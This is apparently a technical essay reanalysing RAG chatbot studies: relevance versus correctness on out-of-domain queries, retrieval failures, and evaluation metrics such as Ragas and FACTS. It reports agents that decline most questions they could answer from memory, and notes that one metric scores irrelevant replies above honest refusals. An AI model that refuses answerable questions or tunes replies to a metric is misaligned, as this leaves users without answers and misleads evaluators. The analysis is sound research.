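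$$0.05 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.67^2}{150} + \frac{0.75^2}{132}} = 0.05 \pm 0.17$$

The interval suggests that correctness on COVID-19 fell by no more than about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and may not have fallen at all. It is more informative than the p-value of 0.571, which does not show that correctness stayed the same, because a small or noisy study can miss a real difference.

The substance use data cannot support a similar claim. The difference in correctness was not significant, but with only 75 answers per group and widely spread scores, correctness could still have fallen by more than half a point, which is more than relevance fell in the COVID-19 study.

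The substance use p-values are also hard to reproduce. An ordinary two-sided t-test on the reported means and standard deviations gives about 0.16 for correctness and 0.003 for relevance, while the paper reports 0.064 and 0.001. The same test comes close to both COVID-19 values. A one-sided test would give about 0.08 for substance use correctness, which is closer but still doesn't match. If 0.064 is right and comes from a two-sided test, the interval narrows to about −0.01 to 0.49, and the evidence that correctness fell is stronger.

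Showing that relevance fell more than correctness requires comparing the two gaps directly. It isn't enough that one p-value is small and the other is not. On COVID-19, the relevance gap exceeds the correctness gap by 0.29 points, with an interval of about 0.06 to 0.52. On substance use, the difference is 0.48 points, but the interval runs from −0.09 to 1.05. So the human ratings show that relevance fell more than correctness on COVID-19, but only suggest it on substance use. Both intervals were calculated as if an answer's relevance and correctness scores were unrelated. If answers that score high on one tend to score high on the other, the true intervals are narrower.

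The true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater than the intervals show, because they are all calculated as if every answer were independent evidence. Six or seven people supplied most of the COVID-19 ratings, so one unusually harsh rater could shift many scores at once.

The fall in relevance on COVID-19 was also modest. The mean was still 4.37, so raters found most replies to the 4chan messages relevant. Only about 5% of all the human relevance ratings were a 1 or a 2. Even if all of those were for out-of-domain answers, they would make up only about a tenth of that group's ratings. Scores for out-of-domain answers were more spread out, which is consistent with most replies being relevant and a minority missing the question badly. On substance use, by contrast, the out-of-domain mean was 2.31, and answers often missed the question.

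### The LLM judge and other generators

GPT-4o also scored the answers as an LLM judge. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used LLM judging again when they repeated the experiment with other generators. They ran the COVID-19 queries through two open models, OLMo-2-1124-13B-Instruct and one listed as Llama-3.2-7B-Instruct, and the substance use queries through GPT-4o. Each cell below gives the in-domain mean, then the out-of-domain mean. The intervals are again calculated from the reported figures.

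| Subject and generator | Relevance | Gap (interval) | Correctness | Gap (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, GPT-4o | 4.61, 4.13 | 0.48 (0.28 to 0.68) | 4.76, 4.78 | −0.02 (−0.16 to 0.12) |
| COVID-19, Llama | 4.25, 3.71 | 0.54 (0.29 to 0.79) | 4.46, 4.44 | 0.02 (−0.15 to 0.19) |
| COVID-19, OLMo | 4.39, 3.69 | 0.70 (0.46 to 0.94) | 4.66, 4.59 | 0.07 (−0.09 to 0.23) |
| Substance use, GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.19, 2.16 | 1.03 (0.56 to 1.50) | 4.87, 4.81 | 0.06 (−0.06 to 0.18) |
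| Substance use, GPT-4o | 4.73, 4.41 | 0.32 (0.07 to 0.57) | 4.84, 4.41 | 0.43 (0.16 to 0.70) |

The paper labels the numbers after the "±" sign as standard deviations, but for the judge's COVID-19 scores they must be variances, which are squared standard deviations. The judge gave whole-number scores from 1 to 5. Scores that average 4.76 on this scale have a standard deviation of at least 0.43, which occurs when they are all fours and fives, but the paper gives 0.35. Elsewhere it gives 2.69, although a standard deviation on this scale can hardly exceed 2. Read as variances, these figures fit the scale and give p-values close to the reported ones. The intervals in the table therefore treat the figures as variances in the three COVID-19 rows. The substance use figures appear to be ordinary standard deviations.

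The three COVID-19 rows agree with the human ratings. Each generator's answers were less relevant when the questions were out-of-domain, with the largest drops for the two open models, and the judge's scores showed no clear change in correctness. Including other generators is useful because GPT-4o scored its own answers in the main experiment, so it could make a factual error in an answer and then mark that error as correct. This is less likely when Llama or OLMo wrote the answer, although GPT-4o would still miss errors that the models share.

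Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues checked the correctness of GPT-4o's COVID-19 answers in two more ways. When they scored all the answers themselves, the scores were 4.68 in-domain and 4.58 out-of-domain (p = 0.215). When they replaced the judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from another company, the scores were 4.70 and 4.77 (p = 0.333). Correctness was therefore slightly lower out-of-domain in the first check and slightly higher in the second. By the same arithmetic, the researchers' own ratings are compatible with a fall of up to about a quarter of a point, so they are consistent with the annotators' ratings but do not narrow the range.

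### What the correctness raters could see

Correctness scores depend on whether the rater can see the question. A rater who sees it may take "correct" to mean that the reply answers the question, as a teacher would when grading, and mark down a factually true but irrelevant reply.

The LLM judge could not do this because its correctness prompt, unlike its relevance prompt, left out the question. That omission makes it easier for correctness scores to hold steady while relevance scores fall, so the judge's result is partly due to the method.

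It is less clear what the human raters saw, because the paper includes the judge's prompts but not the raters' instructions. It describes scoring the relevance and correctness of "each pair", which suggests a question and its answer together. But it uses that phrase for the LLM judge, whose correctness prompt left out the question, so the phrase doesn't show whether the raters saw the question when they scored correctness.

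If the annotators saw the questions, the COVID-19 result is stronger than it looks, because they could have marked irrelevant replies down for correctness and on average hardly did. Seeing the questions could also explain why correctness fell by 0.24 points in the substance use ratings, where relevance was very low. Some annotators may have given lower correctness scores to replies that were true but useless. The judge could not see the questions, and its correctness scores differed by only 0.06 in the same experiment. That fits this explanation, though the judge could also have missed errors that people caught.

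Hiding the question can also hide errors. A reply that accepts a false premise without repeating it would look harmless to the judge.

### The answers nobody could judge

The idea of excluding 18 answers came from the check with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude marked some answers "N/A" because no scientific standard applied to them, although the researchers had not given it that category. The researchers then reviewed the answers themselves and marked 18 as unjudgeable. Claude's results list 17, and 12 answers appear in both sets, so there is reasonable agreement that such answers exist but less about which ones they are.

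When the researchers put these answers back, the human ratings hardly changed, with correctness at 4.41 in-domain and 4.37 out-of-domain (p = 0.587). The LLM judge's in-domain mean was 4.75, but its out-of-domain mean dropped from 4.78 to 4.47, and the gap became statistically significant (p = 0.007).

The size of that drop shows where the excluded answers came from. Even if the judge had given each of them the lowest possible score, at least 12 of the 18 must have been replies to 4chan messages to lower the mean so far. If all 18 were, the judge's average score for them was about 2.2:

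$$\frac{150 \times 4.47 - 132 \times 4.78}{18} \approx 2.2$$

A reply could get a low correctness score without being false. The three queries that GPT-4o never answered each got a one-line refusal, which makes no medical claim. Excluding them raises the judge's out-of-domain mean from 4.47 to 4.54, so the judge must have given each a correctness score of about 1. It seems to have treated replies with no correct medical information as incorrect. Part of the gap remains without the refusals. Among the 281 queries that GPT-4o answered at once, judged correctness was 4.78 in-domain and 4.57 out-of-domain (p = 0.043).

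Leaving out answers that are neither true nor false makes sense if correctness means the truth of statements. However, this excluded up to 18 of the 150 replies to the hostile 4chan messages, or 12%, because they could not be checked against science, compared with few or none of the in-domain replies. Users still receive those replies, and an operator might be unhappy to find its vaccine chatbot giving views on religion. The finding is therefore only that the replies to 4chan messages that could be checked were about as correct as the in-domain ones.

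### How many 4chan messages were really out-of-domain

The experiment treats all 150 messages from the 4chan attack as out-of-domain, but the knowledge base could probably have answered some of them. In a sample of 201 that the researchers labelled by hand, it could answer 47, or 23%. This figure follows from the accuracy of an automatic detector that found no stored query close to any of the 201 messages and so classified them all as out-of-domain. It was right about 154 of them, or 76.6%.

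If the 150 messages in the rating experiment had the same mix, about 35 of them were answerable and belonged in the in-domain group, so the measured gaps are too small. If those 35 got replies as good as those to ordinary in-domain questions, dividing the measured gaps by 0.766 gives the gaps for truly out-of-domain messages. The relevance gap rises from 0.34 to 0.44 points. The correctness gap rises from 0.05 to 0.07, and the upper end of its interval rises from 0.22 to 0.29. Relevance still falls more, but a drop in correctness of nearly 0.3 points becomes harder to rule out.

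The ratings provide a rough check on this reasoning. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to classify the 150 messages, it put 89 outside the domain and 61 inside. Human raters gave replies to the 89 a mean relevance of 4.24, compared with 4.59 for the 61. Mean correctness was 4.25 for the 89 and 4.44 for the 61. These figures appear to include all ten annotators, so they should be compared with the in-domain means from before the removals, which were 4.70 for relevance and 4.33 for correctness. Against those means, replies to the 89 messages that looked most clearly out-of-domain scored 0.46 points lower on relevance and 0.08 points lower on correctness, which is close to the corrected estimates.

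### When a stronger model wrote the substance use answers

The rerun of the substance use study is the hardest result to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that out-of-domain questions mainly harm relevance. With GPT-4o as the generator, judged relevance fell by 0.32 points (p = 0.014) and judged correctness fell by 0.43 (p = 0.002). The study is too small to show that correctness fell more than relevance, but correctness clearly fell, which matters because bad advice about substance use can kill.

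This rerun also changes how to read the original substance use scores. With GPT-3.5-turbo, even the in-domain answers scored only 3.03 for relevance from human raters and 3.19 from the judge. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues suggest that the model was following its instructions closely and that relevance was low because the system could not answer some questions or had retrieved poor material for them. But the judge's in-domain score rose to 4.73 when GPT-4o wrote the answers from the same knowledge base, so poor retrieval can't be the whole explanation unless the search also changed.

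GPT-4o's out-of-domain answers, at 4.41, were also more relevant than GPT-3.5-turbo's in-domain ones. In this study, relevance depended more on the choice of generator than on whether the knowledge base covered the question. The low scores in the original study therefore reflect the use of GPT-3.5-turbo as much as the out-of-domain questions.

Correctness may have fallen because GPT-4o relied less on the retrieved text. When the passages are useless, the model must rely on them less to give a relevant answer, but the knowledge base can then no longer keep that answer accurate. The ratings cannot confirm this explanation because nobody scored whether the answers were grounded in the passages.

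Alternatively, the judge may again have marked down replies that made no checkable claim. If 12% of the out-of-domain answers were of this kind and the judge gave them an average of 2.2, as in the COVID-19 study, they would account for about 0.3 of the 0.43 points. It is unclear whether the rerun excluded such answers. The rerun also used only the LLM judge, so there are no human ratings to show whether GPT-4o said anything false about drugs.

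## Why answers stay true while missing the question, and when they turn false

Relevance fell in both the COVID-19 ratings and GPT-4o's answers to the substance use queries, but correctness fell only in the substance use answers. The same kind of pipeline can produce either result, and tracing the flu question through it shows what determines which one occurs.

### Where the flu reply loses its relevance

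The failure starts when the search returns passages about flu shots because they match the question most closely, even though they don't answer it.

This happens even when the collection is large. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) used 100 questions from real patients and 100 modelled on the US medical licensing exam to search a collection that included research abstracts, clinical guidelines and textbooks. Medical experts then checked whether the 16 top-ranked passages for each question supported the statements that a correct answer must contain. Only 22% of the passages supported any of those statements, even in part, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 did.

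The model then receives the passages with an instruction to use them, as in Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues' prompt. If the passages are about getting two vaccines at one visit, the easiest way to comply is to write about that.

Kim and colleagues' data show how strong this pull is, because GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open model, answered every question with and without the passages. The experts checked how many of the required statements each answer contained. Where no retrieved passage supported a required statement, adding the passages lowered Llama's score from 51.3% to 44.8%, so Llama left out things it would have included without them. GPT-4o's score fell only from 64.2% to 62.1%, which could be chance. Where a passage did support the statement and the answer cited it, both models' scores rose.

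If poor matches cause the loss of relevance, messages further from the knowledge base should get less relevant replies. The COVID-19 ratings fit this. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used a statistical detector to classify the 150 4chan messages by the position of their vectors, and it flagged 48 as out-of-domain. Human raters gave replies to those 48 a mean relevance of 4.04, versus 4.54 for the other 102. Mean correctness was almost the same, at 4.30 and 4.34. The 48 messages may also have been odder or more hostile, so distance may not be the only cause.

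### What can keep the reply true

The flu reply is true because the passage behind it is true. In the COVID-19 system, the stored text consists of approved expert answers, so a model that repeats it will usually be right whatever the question was. This holds only if the text is accurate and up to date, and the reply keeps the passage's subject and qualifications. If a passage states that the vaccine is safe for people with some chronic illnesses and the reply drops the word "some", the reply is false even though the passage is true.

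A model may also ignore the passages and answer from what it learned in training. The reply is then true only if the model learned the fact correctly and the fact hasn't changed since. Kim and colleagues had experts check individual statements in the answers. The table gives the share that were true, grouped by the source each statement cited.

| Source cited for the statement | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
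|---|---|---|
| A relevant retrieved passage | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| An irrelevant retrieved passage | 95.2% | 85.5% |
| A source the model supplied itself | 96.4% | 85.0% |

GPT-4o's statements were nearly as accurate when they cited an irrelevant passage as when they cited a relevant one. Llama's error rate rose from 6.2% with relevant passages to 14.5% with irrelevant ones. A strong model can therefore stay accurate after a bad search, while a weak one depends much more on good passages.

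The middle row could include two kinds of true statement. Kim and colleagues called a passage irrelevant if it supported none of the required statements, so a statement might accurately repeat an irrelevant passage, as the flu reply does. It might also come from the model's training and cite a passage it didn't draw on. The figures don't separate these cases. They also don't show that irrelevant passages caused Llama's errors, since Llama may have cited such passages mostly on topics it would have handled badly anyway.

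A simple calculation shows why correctness can hold steady while relevance falls. Suppose a share $g$ of a reply's statements comes from the passages and the rest from the model's training. If statements from the passages are true at a rate $t_p$ and the others at a rate $t_m$, the overall rate is

$$t = g\,t_p + (1-g)\,t_m$$

When $t_p$ and $t_m$ are both high, changing $g$ makes little difference to $t$. The first and last rows of the table give rough values for the two rates. By those values, moving entirely from passages to training would lower GPT-4o's accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, but Llama's by 8.8. Relevance can still drop when both rates are high, because passages that don't bear on the question do nothing to make the answer relevant.

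Systems can also avoid false statements by being vague. "Flu spreads easily, so take care around older people" is hard to get wrong. In the notation introduced earlier, a vaguer answer has a larger $p$, which is more likely to contain the actual world $w$ but rules out fewer possible answers to the question. Vague statements are still false when they have important exceptions, as "Vaccines are safe for everyone" does. No study covered here measures how often systems give vague answers, so the effect of vagueness on the correctness scores is a guess.

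Short replies are more likely to be free of errors for a similar reason. Kim and colleagues' 800 answers contained 15,970 checkable statements, or about 20 each. If each statement had an independent 97% chance of being true, a reply with three statements would be error-free 91% of the time, compared with 54% for a reply with 20. GPT-4o's answers without retrieval were error-free 68% of the time, and retrieval lowered this by six percentage points. The three-sentence limit in the COVID-19 experiment probably made its replies look safer than longer ones would have.

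Finally, the model can correct the user. Many of the 4chan messages were claims, and an obvious true reply to a hostile claim about vaccines is that it is wrong. Such a correction is also relevant, which might help explain why the 4chan replies scored as high as 4.37 for relevance. The model can correct the user only if it recognises the false premise and has the right fact to counter it, from the documents or from training. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues did not count corrections, so this explanation is also an inference.

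### How a true passage leads to a false answer

Passages on a closely related topic are more dangerous than unrelated ones. Suppose the vaccine chatbot's documents state that people with COVID-19 can infect others for up to ten days. Asked how long people with flu are contagious, a model might reply "up to ten days". That reply is relevant, because it gives a number of days, but the figure is for COVID-19 and is wrong for most adults with flu.

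*Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) reports the same kind of mistake in Llama-2-13B, an early open model. When asked who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*, the model correctly named Steve Burton without retrieval. The search then returned a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing Cooper Barrett, and the model got the question wrong. Replying that Gerhardt plays Cooper would be true but irrelevant, while naming him as the actor who plays Jason would be relevant but false.

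Yoran and colleagues examined questions that the model answered correctly without retrieval but incorrectly with it. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of these cases when the passage was a low-ranked search result, and in 37% when it came from a search for a different question. A passage on a similar subject contains names and numbers of the right kind, which the model can copy. Unrelated passages also lowered the model's average accuracy by more than ten percentage points across five datasets, often without containing the wrong answer.

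Newer evidence suggests that retrieval still worsens the answers to many individual questions. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, compared answers from Falcon3-10B, another small open model, with and without retrieved Wikipedia passages. Retrieval improved answers on average, but on HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from more than one article, it lowered measured answer quality for over 30% of questions. Many of these losses may have been slight, since the gains and losses clustered around zero.

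A prompt can also make a model's answers more relevant but less likely to be true. One version of Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues' prompt told the generator to make "an educated guess" if the context lacked the information, and never to deflect a question. A guess about flu will contain a number of days, so it will be relevant, but whether it is true depends on the model's training. Guessing is fairly safe for flu, which many web pages discuss, but riskier for a new drug or a rare interaction between medicines.

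The same prompt included an instruction not to discourage the user from anything. If the rerun used this prompt, the instruction could explain part of the fall in correctness when GPT-4o answered the substance use queries. Answering more directly could have lowered correctness, because a reply that helps someone do something dangerous with drugs may be medically unsound, while one that avoids the request may contain nothing false. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues do not test this explanation.

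A wrong or outdated passage can make a reply false even when the model makes no mistake. Joren and colleagues looked at wrong answers given with sufficient context and found that the source sometimes disagreed with the dataset's answer key. Either could be at fault, and a model has no easy way to tell which. Training data also goes out of date, so for recent facts the model's memory is not much protection against an old document. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation in which six leading language models did poorly on questions about newly approved drugs.

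### How often models answer without enough evidence

Joren and colleagues measured how often models answer correctly when the retrieved passages do not contain enough information to support a correct answer. Leading models of 2024, such as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so in 35–62% of these cases. An answer counted as correct if it matched an answer key, so these answers were both relevant and true. The remaining 38–65% includes wrong answers and cases where the model declined to answer, so it is not a rate of false answers.

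Joren and colleagues think that knowledge from training explains most of the right answers. But models also correctly answered some questions that they got wrong without any passages, so insufficient passages can still help. One example is the question of who voiced the character whose series includes the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages state that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse and that *Mickey's Safari* is a video game, but not that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series, so the model has to supply that link itself. Other right answers need no knowledge, since random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. Mistakes by the models that labelled the passages and marked the answers account for some of the rest.

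A system that declined to answer whenever its context was insufficient would withhold many correct answers. Joren and colleagues therefore use both the sufficiency of the context and the model's confidence to decide whether to answer.

Joren and colleagues also found that models declined to answer less often when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, GPT-4o declined 34.4% and 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% and 18.6%. Retrieval is meant to cause some of this drop, since the passages often contain the answer. But they worry that the mere presence of text makes a model more confident, even when the text doesn't help. The Gemini figure is poor evidence for this, because a model that declines every question without passages is probably reacting to the wording of the prompt.

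Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026) got different results in *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, which tested agents that can search up to eight times, changing the query after each attempt. The agents used Qwen3.5-Plus, a model from early 2026. The researchers took 400 questions from each of three datasets and removed the passages that supported the answers. One agent used a hybrid search, which combines keyword matching with vectors. The other, LogicalRAG, wrote keyword queries with operators such as AND and NOT. Each cell in the middle three columns gives the hybrid agent's result and then LogicalRAG's. The last column shows how often the model was right in a separate test with no retrieval.

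| Dataset | Declined | Wrong answer | Right answer | Right from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 91.3%, 94.3% | 5.0%, 2.8% | 3.8%, 3.0% | 59.6% |
| HotpotQA | 66.0%, 73.3% | 16.0%, 11.0% | 18.0%, 15.8% | 59.7% |
| MuSiQue | 72.8%, 80.8% | 17.5%, 11.0% | 9.8%, 8.3% | 34.0% |

Both agents declined to answer most of the time, much more often than the 2024 models, but the answers they did give were still unreliable. The hybrid agent was right in 45% of its answers and LogicalRAG in 52%, calculated from the averages across the datasets. The two studies used different prompts and different ways of producing insufficient context, so the newer model may not explain all of the added caution.

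The last column suggests that this caution led the agents to withhold many answers the model could have given from memory. With no retrieval, the model answered about 60% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions correctly. When their searches failed, the agents answered fewer than 4% correctly and declined nearly all the rest. The samples differ, since the no-retrieval test used 1,000 questions per dataset, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Declining is good behaviour for a system that must stick to its documents, but a user who only wanted the answer would be worse off.

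Zeng and colleagues suggest that LogicalRAG gave fewer wrong answers because its searches fail more visibly. A query that requires an exact name can return nothing, and several empty results are a clear sign that the fact is missing. Vector search still returns related passages, as it does for the flu question. The explanation is plausible, and with 1,200 questions, the drop in wrong answers from 12.8% to 8.3% is unlikely to be due to chance. But Zeng and colleagues scored answers against a key, so a true but irrelevant reply would have counted as wrong. Most of these questions ask for a name, a date, or a yes or no, which leaves little room for such replies.

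### Closer to the question, further from the documents

When the passages have no bearing on the question, a reply can't be both relevant and grounded, as the section on definitions showed. One evaluation suggests that a reply can be one without the other even when useful documents are available. Michaels and Johnson (*DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, 2026) entered several systems in a shared task on answering scientific questions. The organisers supplied ten research papers for each question, some of them irrelevant.

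Two of the systems used Gemma-4-31B, a mid-sized open model, and gave it selected chunks of the papers. One of these, the "corrective" system, dropped chunks that looked unhelpful, then had the model write its answer, and then removed citations that did not support their claims. For comparison, Michaels and Johnson gave the full text of the papers to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 1.

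| System | Grounded in the ten papers | Grounded in the cited papers | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, basic | 0.741 | 0.741 | 0.531 |
| Gemma, corrective | 0.784 | 0.758 | 0.476 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.559 | 0.417 | 0.756 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.553 | 0.528 | 0.646 |

The two larger models scored highest for relevance and lowest for groundedness. They were good at finding the right papers. Every paper Claude Opus 4.7 cited was one the organisers had marked as relevant. But much of what the models wrote was not in the papers they cited. Michaels and Johnson inspected the output and concluded that this material came mostly from training.

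An ungrounded claim can still be true. The larger models' answers also shared the most words with the organisers' reference answers, which suggests they contained a good deal of correct material. But word overlap is a crude test of truth, and nobody checked the ungrounded claims one by one. A reader would also struggle to check them, since the cited paper often did not contain the claim.

The comparison has other weaknesses. It covers only 47 questions and relies on one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which nobody had checked against human ratings. The larger models also received different input than Gemma did, and their instructions asked them to synthesise the papers, which encourages them to add things. Comparing the two Gemma systems is fairer because they share a model. There too, the more grounded system was less relevant, partly because it sometimes declined to answer and the relevance score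 penalises that. But the corrective steps produced no statistically significant change in relevance or in groundedness in the cited papers. The evaluation shows that an answer can be relevant without being grounded in its sources, but it doesn't establish how much relevance a system must lose to become more grounded.

### Which questions lead to which failure

The likely failure depends on how the question relates to the documents and on what the model does when they don't fully answer it. The table shows what the evidence suggests for six situations.

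| Situation | Likely reply | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The passages are accurate but don't bear on the question, and the model keeps to them | True but irrelevant | The COVID-19 ratings fit this, but the cause is inferred |
| A passage gives the right kind of fact about the wrong thing | Relevant but false | Yoran and colleagues, with an older model |
| The fact is widely known, and the model may go beyond the passages | Relevant and usually true, but ungrounded | Partly Kim and colleagues, and Michaels and Johnson |
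| The fact is obscure or recent, and the model must guess | Relevant but often false | Inference |
| The question has a false premise | Relevant and true if the model corrects the premise, false if it accepts it | Inference |
| The passages are outdated and don't bear on the question, and the model keeps to them | False and irrelevant | Inference |

An example of the last row is a chatbot that answers the flu question with an old rule about waiting a month between vaccines. Small models may also fail in both ways when the passages are accurate. In Kim and colleagues' data, Llama left out more of the required statements when the passages did not support those statements, and it made more false statements when it cited irrelevant passages. These results are averages over many answers, so they don't show that the same answer failed in both ways.

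A test set's average scores depend on how it mixes these situations. The 4chan messages contained many hostile claims that a model could correct, and many remarks far from anything in the documents. A model can fairly easily say something true in response to either. Polite questions about details that the documents nearly cover, such as whether someone with fibromyalgia can have the vaccine, would give it more chances to apply a true fact to the wrong condition. Correctness would probably fall further on such questions than it did in the COVID-19 ratings.

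## How evaluations score relevance, correctness and refusals

Developers rarely pay people to read every answer, so they rely on automatic metrics to learn which of these failures a system makes. The flu reply would get full marks on some popular metrics, and on one it scores well above an honest "I could not find this in the documents".

### Scores for a single property

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, proposed scores that need no reference answer. Their score for groundedness, which they call faithfulness, takes two steps. A language model breaks the answer into short statements, then checks whether the retrieved passages support each one. If $S$ is the set of statements and $V$ is the set of supported ones, the score is

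$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|}$$

To score relevance, a language model reads the answer without the user's question and writes $n$ questions that the answer could be responding to. An embedding model converts these questions, $q_1, \dots, q_n$, and the real question $q$ into vectors. The score is the average cosine similarity:

$$AR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{sim}(q, q_i)$$

The reasoning is that if an answer addresses the question, a reader should be able to roughly infer the question from the answer alone. In the Ragas documentation page *Response Relevancy*, an answer that gives the date of the first Super Bowl scores 0.917 when the question asks when the game took place. Even a direct and complete answer can therefore score below 1.

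The flu reply makes one claim, that a person can get both vaccines at one visit, and a retrieved passage supports it. Its faithfulness is $1/1 = 1$. Suppose the model then writes three questions from the reply: whether someone can have the two vaccines together, whether they need separate appointments, and whether both shots on one day are safe. With invented similarities of 0.62, 0.51 and 0.58 to the question about how long flu stays contagious, its relevance is

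$$AR = \frac{0.62 + 0.51 + 0.58}{3} = 0.57$$

A reply that gave the contagious period would lead the model to write questions much like the real one. If their similarities to the real question were 0.95, 0.91 and 0.90 (invented figures), the reply would score the average, 0.92. The false reply that flu stops being contagious when the fever starts would score about the same, because Es and colleagues designed the relevance score to leave out factual correctness. The false reply would also score well on faithfulness if a retrieved leaflet contained the same mistake.

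The flu reply scores 0.57, well above zero, because it and the question both mention flu. To flag irrelevant answers, a developer would have to choose a cut-off score, which is as hard as choosing a retrieval threshold.

Near misses are a bigger problem. Suppose someone asks whether people with fibromyalgia can have the vaccine, and the system replies that people with diabetes can. The model would probably reconstruct the question as "Can people with diabetes have the vaccine?", which differs from the original only in the name of the condition. The two questions' vectors are likely to be close, so the reply would get a high score. A retriever that compares questions could have chosen the diabetes answer for the same reason, so a relevance score based on the same kind of similarity will tend to miss the retriever's mistakes.

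DeepEval, another evaluation library, avoids this by using an LLM judge to measure the share of an answer's statements that are relevant to the question. The flu reply would score 0 out of 1, and the diabetes reply should too, provided the judge detects that the condition is wrong.

Muller and colleagues checked both libraries on their 144 tests, using GPT-4 as the judge. Three annotators estimated the share of facts in each answer that were relevant and the share that were faithful to the passages. A library passed a test if its score came within 0.2 of their average, and both libraries failed many of the tests. One answer explained in detail why the dome of the Pantheon is solid. The annotators considered all of it relevant, but Ragas gave it only 0.723 for relevance. Another answer, about Pluto and Neptune, included facts that were faithful to the passages but irrelevant to the question.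 The annotators gave it 1 for faithfulness, but Ragas gave it 0.75 because it let irrelevance lower a score that should have measured only groundedness.

### What happens to a refusal

The original Ragas formulas have no special rule for refusals, but later code does. NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy*, which documents a reimplementation of the Ragas score, describes a step in which the language model also flags noncommittal answers. If the model flags the answer every time it generates a question, the relevance score becomes 0.

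An honest refusal therefore scores 0, while the flu reply scores 0.57. Suppose 80 of 100 questions are in-domain and get answers that score 0.92. If the system declines the other 20, its average is 0.74. If it gives 20 replies like the flu one instead, its average is 0.85. Tuning the system to raise this average would train it to give true but irrelevant answers.

This rule could also distort comparisons between prompts. In *All for law and law for all*, Keisha, Singh and colleagues (2025) used Ragas to evaluate a system that answers questions about legal documents. With GPT-4o-mini, a prompt that stressed accuracy and legal grounding gave higher faithfulness than a standard prompt, but the standard prompt tended to score higher on answer relevancy. Scoring refusals as zero could produce this pattern if the stricter prompt made the model refuse more often.

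For RAGBench, by contrast, Friel and colleagues had GPT-4 label each sentence of an answer as supported or unsupported by the passages. They instructed it to label a sentence as supported if it said the passages lacked the information. Their adherence test can't distinguish the flu reply from an honest refusal, because both pass.

Human labelers did not always share that convention. Friel and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with human labels for answers about a Jeep owner's manual. The two agreed on 76% of all answers, and on 93% after the researchers excluded every answer with a sentence that people had marked as neither supported nor contradicted. Such sentences were often filler or claims that the manual did not mention something.

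Some evaluations score only whether the model refuses. For questions whose passages lack the answer, *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) uses a judge prompt to check whether the response explicitly says that the model can't answer from the context, or admits that its knowledge is limited. The flu reply does neither, so it fails. A reply with an invented number of days would also fail, and a developer couldn't tell from the score which of the two had happened.

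### Scores that join relevance and groundedness

An evaluation can require an answer both to address the question and to be supported. The FACTS Grounding benchmark, which Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, requires both. It gives a model a long document and a request, and tests whether the response keeps to the document. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the first version had 1,719 examples, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments), and used three LLM judges.

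The judges decide whether each response is grounded in the document and whether it sufficiently addresses the request. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) labels a response that fails the second check "ineligible" and counts it as inaccurate, even if the document supports every word. Without this rule, a model could score perfectly by copying a sentence from the document each time. The rule would change the flu reply's result from a pass to a fail.

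Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *GaRAGe*, adapted this method to retrieved passages, which often mix useful and useless text. Professional annotators judged more than 35,000 passages for 2,366 questions, labelling them as answering the question, related, outdated, of unknown relevance or irrelevant. They also wrote reference answers from the relevant passages, but wrote refusals for the 427 questions whose passages were not good enough.

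GPT-4o then judged the models' answers on several scores:

- *Eligibility* is the share of answers that address the request without major issues, compared with the human answer.
- *Unadjusted factuality* is the share in which the passages support every sentence that needs support.
- *Factuality* is the share that meets both conditions.
- *Relevance-aware factuality* is the share that meets both conditions when only the relevant passages count as support.

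An answer can address the question in general terms but take its details from an outdated or irrelevant passage. Ordinary factuality can count those details as correct, but the last score, the relevance-aware version, does not.

The table gives results as percentages for five of the eleven models, all from 2024. The last column covers only the questions the models should have refused to answer.

| Model | Eligible | Fully supported | Both | Both, relevant passages only | Declined when it should |
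|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 62.9 | 59.3 | 52.9 | 31.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 84.9 | 81.1 | 70.5 | 59.4 | 27.2 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 87.8 | 74.5 | 66.6 | 60.7 | 18.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.1 | 68.5 | 64.7 | 48.9 | 25.3 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 80.2 | 61.1 | 49.3 | 46.0 | 7.5 |

Subtracting "both" from "fully supported" gives the share of answers that were grounded but did not adequately address the question, which ranges from 3.5% to 11.8% across the eleven models. This is close to a direct count of replies like the one about vaccines, although it also includes relevant but badly incomplete answers. Support was a poor guide to relevance. For seven of the models, supported answers were at most about two percentage points more likely to be eligible than answers in general.

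GPT-4o was best at addressing the question but only sixth of the eleven at keeping to the passages. Similarly, the larger models in Michaels and Johnson's comparison were relevant but less grounded. GPT-4o was also the judge, so its own scores may be too high.

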